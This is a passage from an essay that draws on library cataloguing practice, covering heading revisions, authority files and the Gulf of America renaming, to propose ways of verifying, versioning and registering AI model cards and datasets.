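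Automatic validation catches missing fields, invalid terms and contradictions. A program can flag a model marked "Apache-2.0" whose parent has the Gemma licence, but an easy way to remove the warning may be dishonest. Jewitt and Li's study, for example, includes a program that could "fix" 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications, meaning that at least one compatible licence was available for the application. Someone still has to check that the application's owner is entitled to use that licence, and the program relies on the model's original label being right.

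Replication tests whether a statement in the record is true. If an outsider runs the same benchmark under the same procedure and gets about the same score, the developer reported the score truthfully. In September 2024, a developer promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough, but other people compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims didn't hold up. For a hosted model, the outsider also needs some assurance that the endpoint is running the model described in the record. Replication can check what a model does now but not how the developer made it, because outsiders can't repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars and used private data.

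An audit by an outsider who can see the training data and logs is the closest equivalent to cataloguing with the item in hand. A dispute in July 2025 shows why the choice of auditor matters. An anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how the spread of the weights changed from layer to layer. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it. An auditor with access to Huawei's training logs could probably have settled the question. But auditors depend on what a company shows them, so their reports should list what they examined and who paid them.

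Penalties for false statements can give developers a reason to tell the truth even about facts that no outsider can see. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. That doesn't cover everything on a public model card. A regulator also has to discover that a statement is false before it can punish anyone, which usually takes an audit, a leak or an employee who speaks up.

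Penalties can also make records less complete. If developers might be fined for a false entry but not for a blank one, cautious developers will leave the field blank. A rule against false statements therefore works best for required fields.

AI records need a place for the results of these checks, and the Library of Congress' "Provided by publisher" note is a good model. Each important entry could include a short, dated note of its source, such as "stated by developer", "read from the files" or "rerun by an outside laboratory". This would take one extra field with a short closed list of options. Readers could then see that a model's stated parentage was consistent with a comparison of weights, while the account of its training data still rested only on the developer's word.

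## Revising names and terms without losing old records

A model card that is accurate when the developer publishes it can be wrong a month later because the model, its name or the meaning of a term has changed. Libraries have revised their headings for more than a century. They have a good routine for this and have seen what happens when people follow only part of it.

### How a library changes a heading

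After the US government renamed the Gulf of Mexico in January 2025, cataloguers had to deal with the subject headings that contained the old name. One was "Banks (Oceanography)--Mexico, Gulf of", for books about shallow areas of the sea floor there. In a tentative list dated 13 February, the Library of Congress (2025) proposed these changes:

1. The heading becomes "Banks (Oceanography)--America, Gulf of", but the record keeps its identifier, sp 91000336. Software that refers to the record by number will still find it.
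2. The old heading stays in the record as a cross-reference to the new one.
3. A note gives both headings and dates the change to March 2025. Staff wrote it in advance, while the list was still open for comments.
4. The records for three individual banks (Bouma, Campeche and Sabine) give the old heading as their broader term, so staff have to edit all three.

The renaming affected 19 headings on this list. It also required edits to 24 other authority records, such as the one for "Gulf States", whose scope note mentions the Gulf. Correcting the catalogue records for books was a separate task.

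Keeping a former heading helps staff as well as readers. The Library of Congress's *MARC Proposal No. 2007-02* (2006) suggests recording old headings even when they would make poor cross-references, because staff can use them to find catalogue records that need correcting.

The dated notes are less dependable. In its approved list for March 2025, the Library of Congress (2025) changed "Dwarf sea horse" to "Dwarf seahorse" without a dated note. One note gives a former heading as "Umbanda (Cults)--Rituals", but the heading was "Umbanda (Cult)--Rituals". A program that took the old heading from the note would search for a form that cataloguers had never authorised.

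The same list cancels the subject record for Traveller, Robert E. Lee's horse, because a record in the name file now covers him, and the cancellation notice gives that record's number. For name records, the Library of Congress' *Descriptive Cataloging Manual* (2016) tells staff never to reuse a cancelled number, even for the same person or thing, and never to turn an existing record into a record for something else. If another record replaces the cancelled one, staff add the old number to the replacement and search for every record that still uses the old heading.

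Splitting a heading takes the most judgement. In November 2021 the Library of Congress split "Illegal aliens" into "Illegal immigration" and "Noncitizens", according to OhioLINK (2022), a consortium of Ohio libraries. A program can replace one heading with another, but after a split someone has to decide whether each book is about illegal immigration, noncitizens or both.

### Catalogues with old and new headings

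Many libraries used to change only some of their records. In *Use of the LCSH System*, Connell (1996) checked the online catalogues of 50 academic libraries in 1993, about two years after the Library of Congress had changed a set of headings. Of 614 cases, each covering one changed heading in one library, 51.3% had only the new heading, 39.1% had both and 9.6% had only the old one.

When a catalogue contains both old and new headings, a search for the new heading misses the books still listed under the old one. One library solved this with little effort by leaving its old records unchanged and making a search for either "Chemical evolution" or "Molecular evolution" find the books under both. This works well when two headings mean the same thing, but not when one heading has been split into several.

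Software now does much of this work. According to OCLC's *Control headings*, cataloguers can link a heading in its shared catalogue to an authority record, and the heading then updates automatically when that record changes. Since 2012, an OCLC program has also searched the whole catalogue for headings to link. Connell's figures are therefore a poor guide to catalogues today, but there are still gaps.

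*Subdivided LCSH headings should be flipped by Preferred Term Correction*, a request on the forum of the library software company Ex Libris, describes a heading change that the software applied only in part. The Library of Congress had changed "Germany--Politics and government--19th century" to end in "1789-1900". The software corrected that exact heading but missed longer ones, such as those ending in "19th century--Poetry". According to the request, staff had to correct hundreds or thousands of headings by hand.

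Derived vocabularies cause another gap. OCLC uses the Library of Congress headings in a record to add simpler ones, called FAST headings. But according to OCLC's *If a change is made to a Library of Congress subject heading*, FAST headings do not strictly follow later changes to the Library of Congress headings. One record can therefore have a new heading from one vocabulary and an outdated one from the other. A fine-tuned model's card could become outdated in the same way if its developer copied a description from the parent model's card and never checked that card again.

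The amount of work also varies greatly. WRLC, a library consortium in the Washington area, updated 22 catalogue records when it changed "Paralytics" to "People with Paralysis" and 1,231 when it changed "Racially mixed" to "Multiracial". Even the institution that makes the changes can't finish them all at once. In 2014 the Library of Congress warned that headings in its authority and catalogue records would not match for a time because a program had to change one set before the other.

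### When the term stays and its meaning moves

The harder case is a term or number that stays the same while the subject it covers changes. In *The Strange Case of Eugenics*, Tennis (2012) traced eugenics through the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many libraries use to arrange their shelves. Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population through selective breeding, first appeared in the 1911 edition as part of biology.

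| Decade | Numbers Dewey provided for eugenics |
|---|---|
| 1910s | Two in biology (575.1 and 575.6), one in applied sciences (613.94) |
| 1940s | One in biology, one in philosophy, three in social sciences, one in applied sciences |
| 1950s | Two in social sciences, two in applied sciences |
| 1960s | One in applied sciences, with no index entry for eugenics |
| 1980s | One in philosophy, six in social sciences, one in applied sciences |
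| 2000s | One in philosophy, five in social sciences, one in applied sciences |

Dewey's editors had reason to take eugenics out of biology, since few people still considered it a science. But 575.6, once the number for eugenics, is now the number for the reproductive parts of plants. A eugenics book that was given that number in 1915 and never reclassified now sits among botany books, far from newer books on eugenics. Moving it means correcting the record, relabelling the spine and finding space on another shelf, and Tennis assumes that libraries generally don't do this.

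*Collocative Integrity and Our Many Varied Subjects*, a later study by Tennis, used catalogue records from 665 libraries to see how often cataloguers followed Dewey. About 28% of the books on eugenics had a number that Dewey provided for the subject, compared with about 59% of the books on anatomy, a subject that had moved much less within Dewey.

The revisions don't explain this difference, since only about 1% of the eugenics books had an outdated number, compared with 9% of the anatomy books. Most of the other eugenics books had numbers that Dewey had not provided for eugenics. Some of these choices were probably sensible, since a book on eugenics in Nazi Germany could reasonably go under German history. The study also compared each book with the edition in use around the time it was catalogued, so the 1915 book among the botany books would presumably count as correctly placed.

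### Comparing risk ratings across years

AI developers revise their categories much faster than Dewey's editors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, had four categories and four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. The second, from April 2025, changed the categories and kept only the top two levels. OpenAI rated o3-mini under the first version in January 2025 and o3 under the second that April.

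| Category in 2023 | o3-mini | Category in 2025 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium | None | No rating |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | Biological and chemical | Below high |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Cybersecurity | Below high |
| Model autonomy | Medium | AI self-improvement | Below high |

A chart of these ratings would mislead readers. The line for persuasion stops in 2025, so a reader might conclude that the danger had passed, when OpenAI had decided to handle persuasion under other policies. In the second row, "below high" includes both low and medium on the old scale, so a reader can't tell from the ratings whether the risk rose or fell. That row's category is also narrower than before, because OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

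The cybersecurity category kept its name, but the definition of "high" changed enough that a model could meet one version and not the other. In 2023 a model reached that level if it could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. The 2025 definition centres on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

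It is better to revise a bad definition than to keep it forever for the sake of tidy charts. The framework's version should then appear beside every rating, and a few older models should be rated under the new definitions. This takes little work if the old test results are enough to make the judgement. If the new definition requires new tests, someone has to run the old model again, which may be impossible after the company retires it.

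### Outdated cards and withdrawn datasets

Mamirov and colleagues write that documentation often stays the same while a model changes, and that even major changes to its capabilities or safety measures rarely prompt an update. They state this as background and did not measure it. The best available figure is still from the 2025 study of model names on Hugging Face, which found that 41% of weight changes went unrecorded. Some of those changes may have been harmless, such as saving the same weights in another format, so the share of outdated cards could be lower. Hugging Face keeps a dated history of each repository, so a program could easily find cards that are older than their weights, and people could then check a sample.

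Withdrawing a dataset is harder than updating a card, because other people already have copies. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of photographs of people. Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had gone offline in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers kept using both, often through derived datasets with other names.

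Later cases have followed the same pattern on a larger scale. LAION-5B was a list of more than five billion links to images that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that it included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the group that made the list, took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Neither step changed the models already trained on the original, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway removed its repository for that model, also in August 2024, but another account on Hugging Face offers a copy.

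A withdrawal notice should give the reason, because a fault in a dataset does not always affect its derivatives. MIT withdrew the image collection Tiny Images in 2020, largely because some of its labels were slurs. CIFAR-10, a popular dataset for testing image classifiers, uses pictures from Tiny Images, but its creators had people relabel them with ten harmless categories such as "frog" and "truck". A user who knows only that MIT withdrew Tiny Images can't tell whether CIFAR-10 has the same fault.

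Removing a withdrawn dataset's page is the worst option because it also removes the explanation. For Books3, a collection of pirated books, Hugging Face instead kept a page that described the dataset as defunct because of reported copyright infringement. But users of a derivative will see such a notice only if the derivative's record links to the original page, and few model records name any training dataset.

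### A maintenance procedure and its costs

The library routine can be adapted to AI records. The costs below are for a developer who releases a new version of a model every three weeks, or about 17 a year.

| Step | What the maintainer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | Keeps every revision of the card, with its date and a line on what changed | Very low where the platform saves revisions automatically |
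| Permanent identifiers | Gives each version of the model a number and never reuses it | Low for the developer; a shared file also needs someone to check for duplicates |
| Redirects | Points a model's former name to its new one | Low, but someone has to reserve the old name permanently |
| Withdrawal notices | Keeps the page and states what happened, when, why and what replaces the model or dataset | Low to write, high to trace every derivative |
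| New records | Creates a record whenever the weights change in a way that could change the answers | Low for the description, high for new tests |

Libraries can usually discard an old form of a heading once they have corrected every record, but old versions of a model card remain useful. If a hospital chose a model last year, someone investigating that choice needs the card that the hospital read. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that a card presented as current match the latest version of the model, and that a card with information added after release give the date of its last update. They only ask developers to consider whether and how to keep older versions, and their field for maintenance and retirement is optional. Since storing old cards costs little, NIST could reasonably require developers to keep them.

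Redirects are for models whose names have changed, and should not send readers from an old version to a new one. A researcher looking for Mistral 7B v0.1 needs that version's record, with a link to v0.3, because the two have different weights. Old names also need protection from reuse. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that an attacker could register the abandoned name of a Hugging Face account and upload a malicious model at an address that other people's software still used. The Library of Congress' ban on reusing numbers keeps an old number in a catalogue from leading to a different record.

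Changes too small to require a new record go in the existing one. Correcting a licence or adding a newly discovered limitation calls for a new revision of the model card, because the model itself hasn't changed. If a provider changes only the filter around a hosted model, the change and its date belong in the endpoint's record.

Writing 17 descriptions a year would take less than 12 hours at about 40 minutes each, the time the Hugging Face employee needed for a detailed card. Testing takes more time and money, especially when it involves outside experts or long tasks for agents. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to copy the previous version's scores into the new record.

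Amironesei and Dunietz warn that the more thorough a card is, the harder it is to keep current. They suggest dividing documentation into parts that a developer can replace separately. On release day, the developer could publish a short record with the new version's identifier, date, parent and known changes, and mark the test results as "not yet available". If it includes the previous version's scores, it should label them with that version's identifier.

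## Who maintains the shared file and who has to follow it

A developer can keep its own model cards current, but it can't stop another company from giving a different model the same name, or make others write "hallucination" instead of "confabulation". Consistent names and terms require a shared file, and somebody has to pay for it, settle disputes about it and get other people to use it. Most American libraries leave this to their cataloguing authority, the Library of Congress, which decides what goes into the shared file, and they follow its decisions.

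### How the Library of Congress divides the work

The Library of Congress shares the work of writing authority records with outsiders through two cooperative programmes it runs, NACO for names and SACO for subjects. Outsiders have much more power in NACO.

NACO members add records directly to the name file, and only they may create or revise them. According to the Library of Congress' *What is NACO?*, staff at a new member institution complete about five days of training and a period of review before working independently. A large member has to contribute 200 records a year and a smaller one 100. Libraries that can't produce that many can pool their work in a group called a funnel.

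SACO members can only make proposals. Any institution can join without paying a membership fee, but the Library of Congress expects members to make 12 proposals a year and know its manual well. A proposer has to cite a work that needs the heading, which is the literary warrant that any thesaurus compiler looks for. The proposer can also add evidence of the words people use in reviews, blogs or social media.

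The Library of Congress' *SACO Proposal Workflow* gives a timetable of nine to ten weeks for a proposal. A specialist checks the proposal's form in the first week, and staff then post a tentative list online. Anyone can comment during weeks five and six. An editorial meeting approves, amends or rejects each proposal or sends it back for more work, and the Library publishes its reasons for the ones it did not approve. Violet Fox, a cataloguer at Northwestern University and a critic of the Library's recent decisions, says that in practice most proposals take a few months and complex ones take six months or more.

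It makes sense to delegate name records more freely than subject terms. A name record concerns one person or organisation, and a trained cataloguer can settle most questions about it from the evidence. A new subject term affects the terms around it, so somebody has to consider the whole vocabulary. An authority for AI records could divide its work the same way, with trained contributors identifying models and a central group deciding what terms such as "hallucination" cover.

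The central group's preferences then matter a great deal. In 2008 the Library rejected "Water scarcity" as a heading and told cataloguers to keep using "Water-supply", which required no judgement about how much water there was. *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) examines rejections like this one from July 2005 to December 2024 and argues that the Library used neutrality as a reason to keep out headings about prejudice, or to hide the subject under vaguer terms. The study covers only rejected proposals, and most proposals are routine, so it is better evidence of how the Library justified its refusals than of how often it refused.

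Congress has also influenced the vocabulary. In 2016 the Library announced that it would replace the heading "Illegal aliens", but it backed down under political pressure and made a different change only in November 2021. In 2017 it issued a written preference for neutral terms, which Bailund and colleagues trace to that dispute and to a law Congress passed about openness in approving headings.

### Why other libraries follow

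No law requires a public library in Delaware to use these headings. It uses them mainly because the catalogue records it receives already contain them. John Mark Ockerbloom, who runs a catalogue of free online books called the Online Books Page, writes on his blog, Everybody's Libraries, that few libraries can afford to create and maintain their own headings, while the Library of Congress already does so and supplies many of the records that others use. Libraries with the same headings can also share cataloguing work and search one another's collections. These advantages usually outweigh the annoyance of a badly chosen term.

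Software has made following the shared file almost automatic. Kate Dunn of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described in the WAML Information Bulletin's *Round Up about the “Gulf of ‘America’”* (2025) how this works for libraries that use the Alma catalogue system. The Library of Congress distributes a changed authority record, Alma's maker loads it in a weekly update, and a program that runs daily replaces the old heading in each library's catalogue without anyone at the library having to approve the change.

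Delaware's libraries update their authority records quarterly, so their catalogue can be a few months behind. *Geographic Renaming* (2025), a set of prepared answers for staff to give the public, states that the headings "are not locally determined".

A national library has more freedom than a town library because it has the staff to maintain its own list. Library and Archives Canada follows the Library of Congress as closely as possible but keeps a separate list for subjects on which Canadian needs differ.

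### The Gulf of Mexico, Denali and Lake Ontario

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order to rename the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America and the Alaskan mountain Denali as Mount McKinley. On 7 February the Secretary of the Interior told the US Board on Geographic Names, which standardises place names for federal agencies, to rename the Gulf immediately.

The Library of Congress then prepared a special list of 45 revisions to its subject headings and the records linked to them. The list was dated 13 February, but cataloguers first heard of it on the morning of 18 February, when the Library sent out a notice at 8:30 a.m. Comments were due the same day. Lantrip (2025) forwarded the notice to colleagues in Oregon in *Deadline today for comments for Library of Congress*. The comment period is usually about three weeks, according to Fox, who pointed out that cataloguers in countries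 ahead of Washington's time zone had no real chance to reply.

The next day, Judith Cannan, the head of the division responsible for the headings, explained that the Library "defers to the United States Board on Geographic Names". In *SAC response to LCSH Tentative List 2412a, Gulf of Mexico, Mount Denali* (Joyce 2025), a member of the American Library Association's Subject Analysis Committee shared the committee's objections and concluded from Cannan's reply that the changes would go ahead anyway. They took effect in mid-March.

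The blog post *Name Changes for Gulf of Mexico & Mount Denali* (2025) reproduces the committee's letter. The committee first objected that the change lacked literary warrant, since the old name had been in use for centuries and the new one for less than a month. It also cited the Library's guidelines on Indigenous headings, which give preference to the name that the people concerned use themselves. As a precedent, it pointed to the heading "Biafra, Bight of", which the Library still uses although Nigeria renamed that West African bay the Bight of Bonny in the 1970s.

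The committee's hardest objection to answer is that the Library applied the new name more widely than the president's order did. The order renamed only the American part of the Gulf, as far as the sea boundaries with Mexico and Cuba, but the Library replaced the old name everywhere. In the approved list from the Library of Congress (2025), the record for the Bay of Campeche, which is in Mexico, therefore has "America, Gulf of" as its broader term. A cataloguer who followed the order exactly would have needed two headings, one for the whole body of water and one for the American part.

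The Library's stated reason is partly convincing. Its manual gives preference to the Board's decisions, and Fox was not surprised that the Library followed this one. But Matthew Haugen, a cataloguer at Columbia University, noted that the same page also includes an instruction to consult other standard authorities. The Library also departs from the Board in some headings, such as "Great Britain" for the United Kingdom. And while a policy of following the Board explains the choice of name, it doesn't explain why cataloguers had less than a day to comment on it.

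The next renaming was faster. On 27 August 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library scheduled its proposal on 3 September, published it on 4 September and approved it on 11 September. This time it accepted no comments. The Library of Congress (2026) list cites a law of July 1947 on standardising geographic names among federal departments. That law gave the Board its present form, so the reason is much the same as in 2025. The law was also in force throughout the decades when the Library invited comments.

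The list changed the headings for the lake, its region and its watershed. It also changed the broader term for the Golden Horseshoe, the heavily populated part of Ontario around Toronto, to "America, Lake, Region". A companion list from the Library of Congress proposed the new name for a class of books on the War of 1812, which would place the 1813 fighting between American and British forces on Lake America. Sanford Berman, a librarian who has campaigned for better headings for decades, had written to the Library on 28 August asking it not to make the change.

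Fox calls the 2025 decision "anticipatory obedience", meaning that the Library did what it thought the government wanted before anyone told it to. She acknowledges that she doesn't know whether someone gave the Library private instructions. Delaware's prepared answers mention that Congress controls the Library's budget and that the president can dismiss the Librarian. Both would make any such institution cautious.

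The Library took more than five years over the heading "Illegal aliens" and eight days over Lake Ontario. Anyone's motives are harder to establish than this difference, but the published timetable was a poor guide to how the Library would handle a politically sensitive change in either direction.

Once the Library had decided, the new names spread through the same weekly updates and daily programs as any other revision. Those updates also replaced "Gays" with "Gay people" and "Slaves" with "Enslaved persons" in 2023, changes that many of the same critics welcomed. A central file spreads a decision quickly whether or not it is a good one. In January 2026, for example, the Library gave a month's notice that it would stop adding form subdivisions, the part of a heading that identifies a book as a dictionary or a periodical. According to *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of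 Congress*, this left many libraries rushing to adjust.

An AI platform could do the same thing with less warning. If it redefined its "open source" tag to include models whose licences forbid some uses, the tag's meaning would change overnight on thousands of cards that no developer had edited. The rules of an authority for AI records should set a minimum comment period and list the few emergencies that justify an exception. That list might include a tag that exposes users to legal trouble, but it would not include a new name for a lake.

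### Keeping the old name in one catalogue

The day after the president's order, Ockerbloom announced that the Online Books Page would keep "Lake Ontario" whatever the Library of Congress did. He judges a heading by whether readers can find things with it, whether it respects the people concerned, and whether it matches other libraries' headings. "Lake America" failed the first test because few people would search for it. It failed the second because the president had ignored the people who live around the lake and announced the change as retaliation against Canada in a trade dispute.

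Only the third test favoured the new name, and software has made that test less important. Ockerbloom's programs already revise some headings in the records he imports and convert between his headings and the Library's, so a reader can still follow a link from his catalogue to a search in another. He would reconsider if everyday usage changed or if a proper consultation approved the new name.

This plan is sensible for someone who can write the software, and it helps that the lake's authority record kept its number. But someone has to keep the exceptions up to date. If the Library creates a heading for a future oil spill in "Lake America", they have to notice it and add it to the conversion table. The Subject Analysis Committee warned that many libraries lack the staff or the technical means to make local changes at all.

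A large company can make local choice of names much easier for its users. Google's *How GNIS' Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S. will appear* (2026) explains that the company's maps show "Lake America" to people in the United States, "Lake Ontario" to people in Canada and both names to everyone else. The lake needs only one entry, with two names and a rule for which to show. A catalogue of AI models could similarly show "confabulation" to a hospital and "hallucination" to a software company, as long as both words led to the same entry in the file.

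### Linking files instead of merging them

Librarians once had more ambitious plans for sharing records across borders. In the 1970s their international federation set up an office to promote having each country catalogue its own publications once, for libraries everywhere to use. By the late 1990s librarians were discussing a single international authority file, but several attempts to create one failed. National libraries had already built large files for readers of different languages, and replacing them would have been slow and expensive.

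VIAF, the Virtual International Authority File, took a cheaper approach and linked the national files without changing them. The Library of Congress, the German National Library and OCLC began testing this in April 1998. They formed a consortium in 2003, the French national library joined in 2007, and OCLC has run VIAF as one of its services since 2012. It now covers dozens of files from around the world.

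A program compares VIAF members' records every month and groups those that seem to describe the same person, organisation or work. Each group has a VIAF number and shows the name each member prefers. Japan's national library can keep its heading for Winston Churchill in Japanese while the Library of Congress keeps its own in English, and a reader who starts from either can reach the other. If one library makes an unpopular decision about a name, the others don't have to copy it.

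If VIAF's program confuses the two Winston Churchills, it will link the wrong records, and everyone who relies on that link will repeat the mistake. VIAF's numbers can also change, because the program sometimes splits or merges groups of records when it gets new evidence. Someone who needs a permanent identifier is safer citing the number from a national file.

Linking two files also doesn't make them divide the world in the same way. If one library has separate records for George Harrison and Nelson Wilbury and another has a single record for both, no pair of records matches exactly. Similarly, a file that used "Gulf of America" only for American waters would have to link that record to the Gulf of Mexico as "part of", because "same as" would be false.

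AI models would need even more careful links, because names such as Ollama's "mistral" have moved from one version to another. A link between that name and Mistral 7B v0.1 was correct only for a time. Each link should record the relationship, the dates when it was correct and who checked it. Library and Archives Canada does some of this by hand for its *Canadian Subject Headings*. It departs from the American headings only after a review, and it can record the equivalent American heading in the Canadian record.

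### Candidates for an AI authority

No institution does for AI records what the Library of Congress does for books, but several do part of the job. The table compares them with the Library.

| Institution | Who pays | Who decides | How changes happen | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | US taxpayers, plus members' staff time | The Library | Tentative lists, usually with a comment period | No outside library by law, but most import its records |
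| NIST, then ISO committees | US taxpayers for the draft; later, mostly the committee members' employers | NIST for the draft; later, national standards bodies | Public comment, then votes by committee | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| MLCommons | Mainly its member organisations | Its working group on Croissant | New numbered versions | Anyone who wants to publish a valid Croissant file |
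| Hugging Face | The company, from investors and customers | The company | Changes to its website and software | Anyone who publishes there, in the fields that the software checks |
| NeurIPS | Mainly registration fees and sponsors | The organisers | Each year's submission rules | Authors who submit datasets |
| European Union | European taxpayers, plus developers' staff time | The European Commission, with outside experts for one of the forms | New versions of the forms, or new law | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |

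NIST doesn't want to maintain its templates permanently. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that NIST will send the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. If that committee proposes the document and the international committee accepts it, NIST will be "just one voice among many" and does not expect to maintain the document further. The word "shall" in the draft has no legal force and only marks what a developer must do before claiming to follow the standard.

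Companies and governments outside the United States are more likely to accept fields that their own representatives have voted on, and no president can quickly rename those fields. But ISO normally reviews a published standard only about every five years, which may be often enough for the main fields of a model card but not for a list of model names.

MLCommons has the best record of persuading software makers to use its work. Some platforms generate files in its Croissant format, and according to MLCommons, Croissant datasets can be loaded by the machine-learning tools TensorFlow and PyTorch and the data-publishing programs Dataverse and CKAN. A developer who writes a valid file therefore gets a dataset that these programs can load. But Croissant is a format for datasets, and maintaining a file of model names would be a new kind of work for MLCommons. Its members also include large AI companies,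 which would have an interest in how the file described their models.

Hugging Face has the most direct control because it designs the form that publishers fill in. It could make the parent model field mandatory or remove it tomorrow, and it would not have to hold a ballot or publish a tentative list first.

Any candidate that hopes to copy NACO would struggle with the number of datasets. Arda and colleagues cite more than 500,000 public datasets on Hugging Face and more than 32,000 new ones a month in 2025. At that rate, writing one authority record by hand for each new dataset would mean 384,000 records a year. That would take 1,920 institutions, each contributing the 200 records a year that NACO asks of a large member. Trained people could write records for the datasets and models that many others depend on, while software wrote the rest and marked them as unchecked.

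Unlike standards bodies, NeurIPS can turn away researchers who haven't filled in the form. In surveys after the 2025 conference had accepted its papers, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and producing Croissant files. The true figure could be higher, since the surveys would have missed anyone who gave up. Once the conference has published a paper, it has little power to make an author update the file.

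The European Union is the only candidate with a law requiring documentation. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A voluntary code of practice published the same month includes a Model Documentation Form that covers most of the other information. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

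The Model Documentation Form has fixed fields, and signatories promise to keep old versions for ten years after a model's release, which is an improvement on most public model cards. But the public may never see a completed form, because some entries are for companies that use the model and others are only for regulators who ask for them. The Act also exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties, though not from the training summary, and the Commission's guidelines leave out most developers who only fine-tune someone else's model. The forms could make the largest companies' records more uniform but do little for the millions of other models on Hugging Face.

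All of these institutions set fields or formats, and some control a few terms. None has committed to keeping a permanent public file that matches all of a model's names to one identifier. The Evaluation Cards project has begun to match names this way for test results, but a research project can end when its funding runs out or its researchers leave.

### What happened when Papers with Code closed

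Papers with Code was the closest thing machine learning had to a shared register of results. It began in 2018 as a website that linked research papers to their code, and Facebook, now Meta, took it over the following year. It grew to include dataset descriptions and leaderboards for thousands of benchmarks, which volunteers helped edit. Researchers often looked there first for the best published score on a benchmark.

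Nobody had appointed Papers with Code as an authority, and Meta had no obligation to keep it going. In July 2025 Meta closed the site with little public warning and redirected its web address to GitHub. Hugging Face, with Meta's cooperation, launched a page called Trending Papers to help people find new papers and their code, but the page did not take over the old leaderboards at launch.

The data survived because Papers with Code had regularly published it as files that anyone could download and reuse. People can still consult copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. But nobody maintained the old tables by adding new scores or correcting mistakes, and two people who repaired their own copies would soon have different versions. Links to the site also stopped leading to the pages that authors had cited, so anyone who had used those addresses as identifiers for datasets or benchmarks needed an archive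 to find out what they referred to.

A register of AI models could prepare for this at little cost. It should publish complete copies on a fixed schedule, under a licence that lets others continue the work. Its identifiers should not depend on a web address that one company owns. It also needs a named successor that has agreed to take over, because someone will still have to handle reports of wrong entries.

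### One authority, linked files or local choice

The best argument for one authority is that finding every model trained on a faulty dataset is far easier when all platforms use the same identifier for that dataset. Small developers benefit most, because they can adopt decisions they could never research themselves. A single file also gives people one place to object, as the cataloguers did in their letter about the Gulf, although they lost the argument.

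Linked files are more realistic internationally than a single shared file. Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope already have their own records and users, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's institutions decide what to call a model. Linking lets the platforms cooperate without settling who decides, and if one file closes or comes under political pressure, the others continue. Someone still has to pay for checking the links, which is easy to neglect because each platform's own records look fine without the links.

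Local choice is best for the words that readers see. A catalogue exists for its users, and Ockerbloom knows better than an office in Washington what his readers will type. Local choice also limits the damage from a bad central decision. But somebody has to maintain every local exception, so poorer libraries have less choice.

These arguments apply to different parts of a record, so an AI catalogue doesn't have to follow the same one throughout. Catalogues can prefer different names for the same model or dataset as long as they use the same identifier, since nobody benefits from local variation in identifiers. Terms with legal or safety consequences, such as those for licences, need shared definitions that change only through a slow, public process.

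Book publishers share a system of identifiers without giving one office control over everything else. The International ISBN Agency allots blocks of numbers to national and regional agencies, which issue them to publishers. The agencies don't decide what a book is about or whether it is any good, which leaves less to dispute. Hugging Face, ModelScope and other platforms could likewise issue numbers for models from their own blocks, and the numbers would remain valid if a platform closed. Two platforms would sometimes give the same weights different numbers. Comparing file hashes would catch many of these duplicates, and a person could check the rest.
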